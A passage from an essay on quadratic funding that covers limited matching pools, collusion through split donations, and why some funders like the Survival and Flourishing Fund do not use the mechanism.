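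The sponsor's money is usually limited. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines how much efficiency is lost when the matching pool is limited. The Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk by Tabarrok, lists the need for outside money as quadratic funding's drawback compared with refund bonuses. Scaling down every match to fit the pool doesn't restore the balance across routes. If the sponsor in the example divided $10 million in proportion to the matches, work on concentration of power would get about $37,000.

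The formula also does little for a field with a few large funders. A foundation that is a project's only donor gets no match. But if it passes its $10,000 through 100 friends, the project gets $1 million, so the organizer has to verify who the donors are and watch for collusion.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons don't use quadratic funding, since the number of people who support a project doesn't enter their calculations. A platform with many small donors, such as Manifund, could still use it to find projects within a route that a wide range of people value. The sponsor would have to set the size of each route's matching pool beforehand, so that popularity affected which projects received money but not how much each route got.
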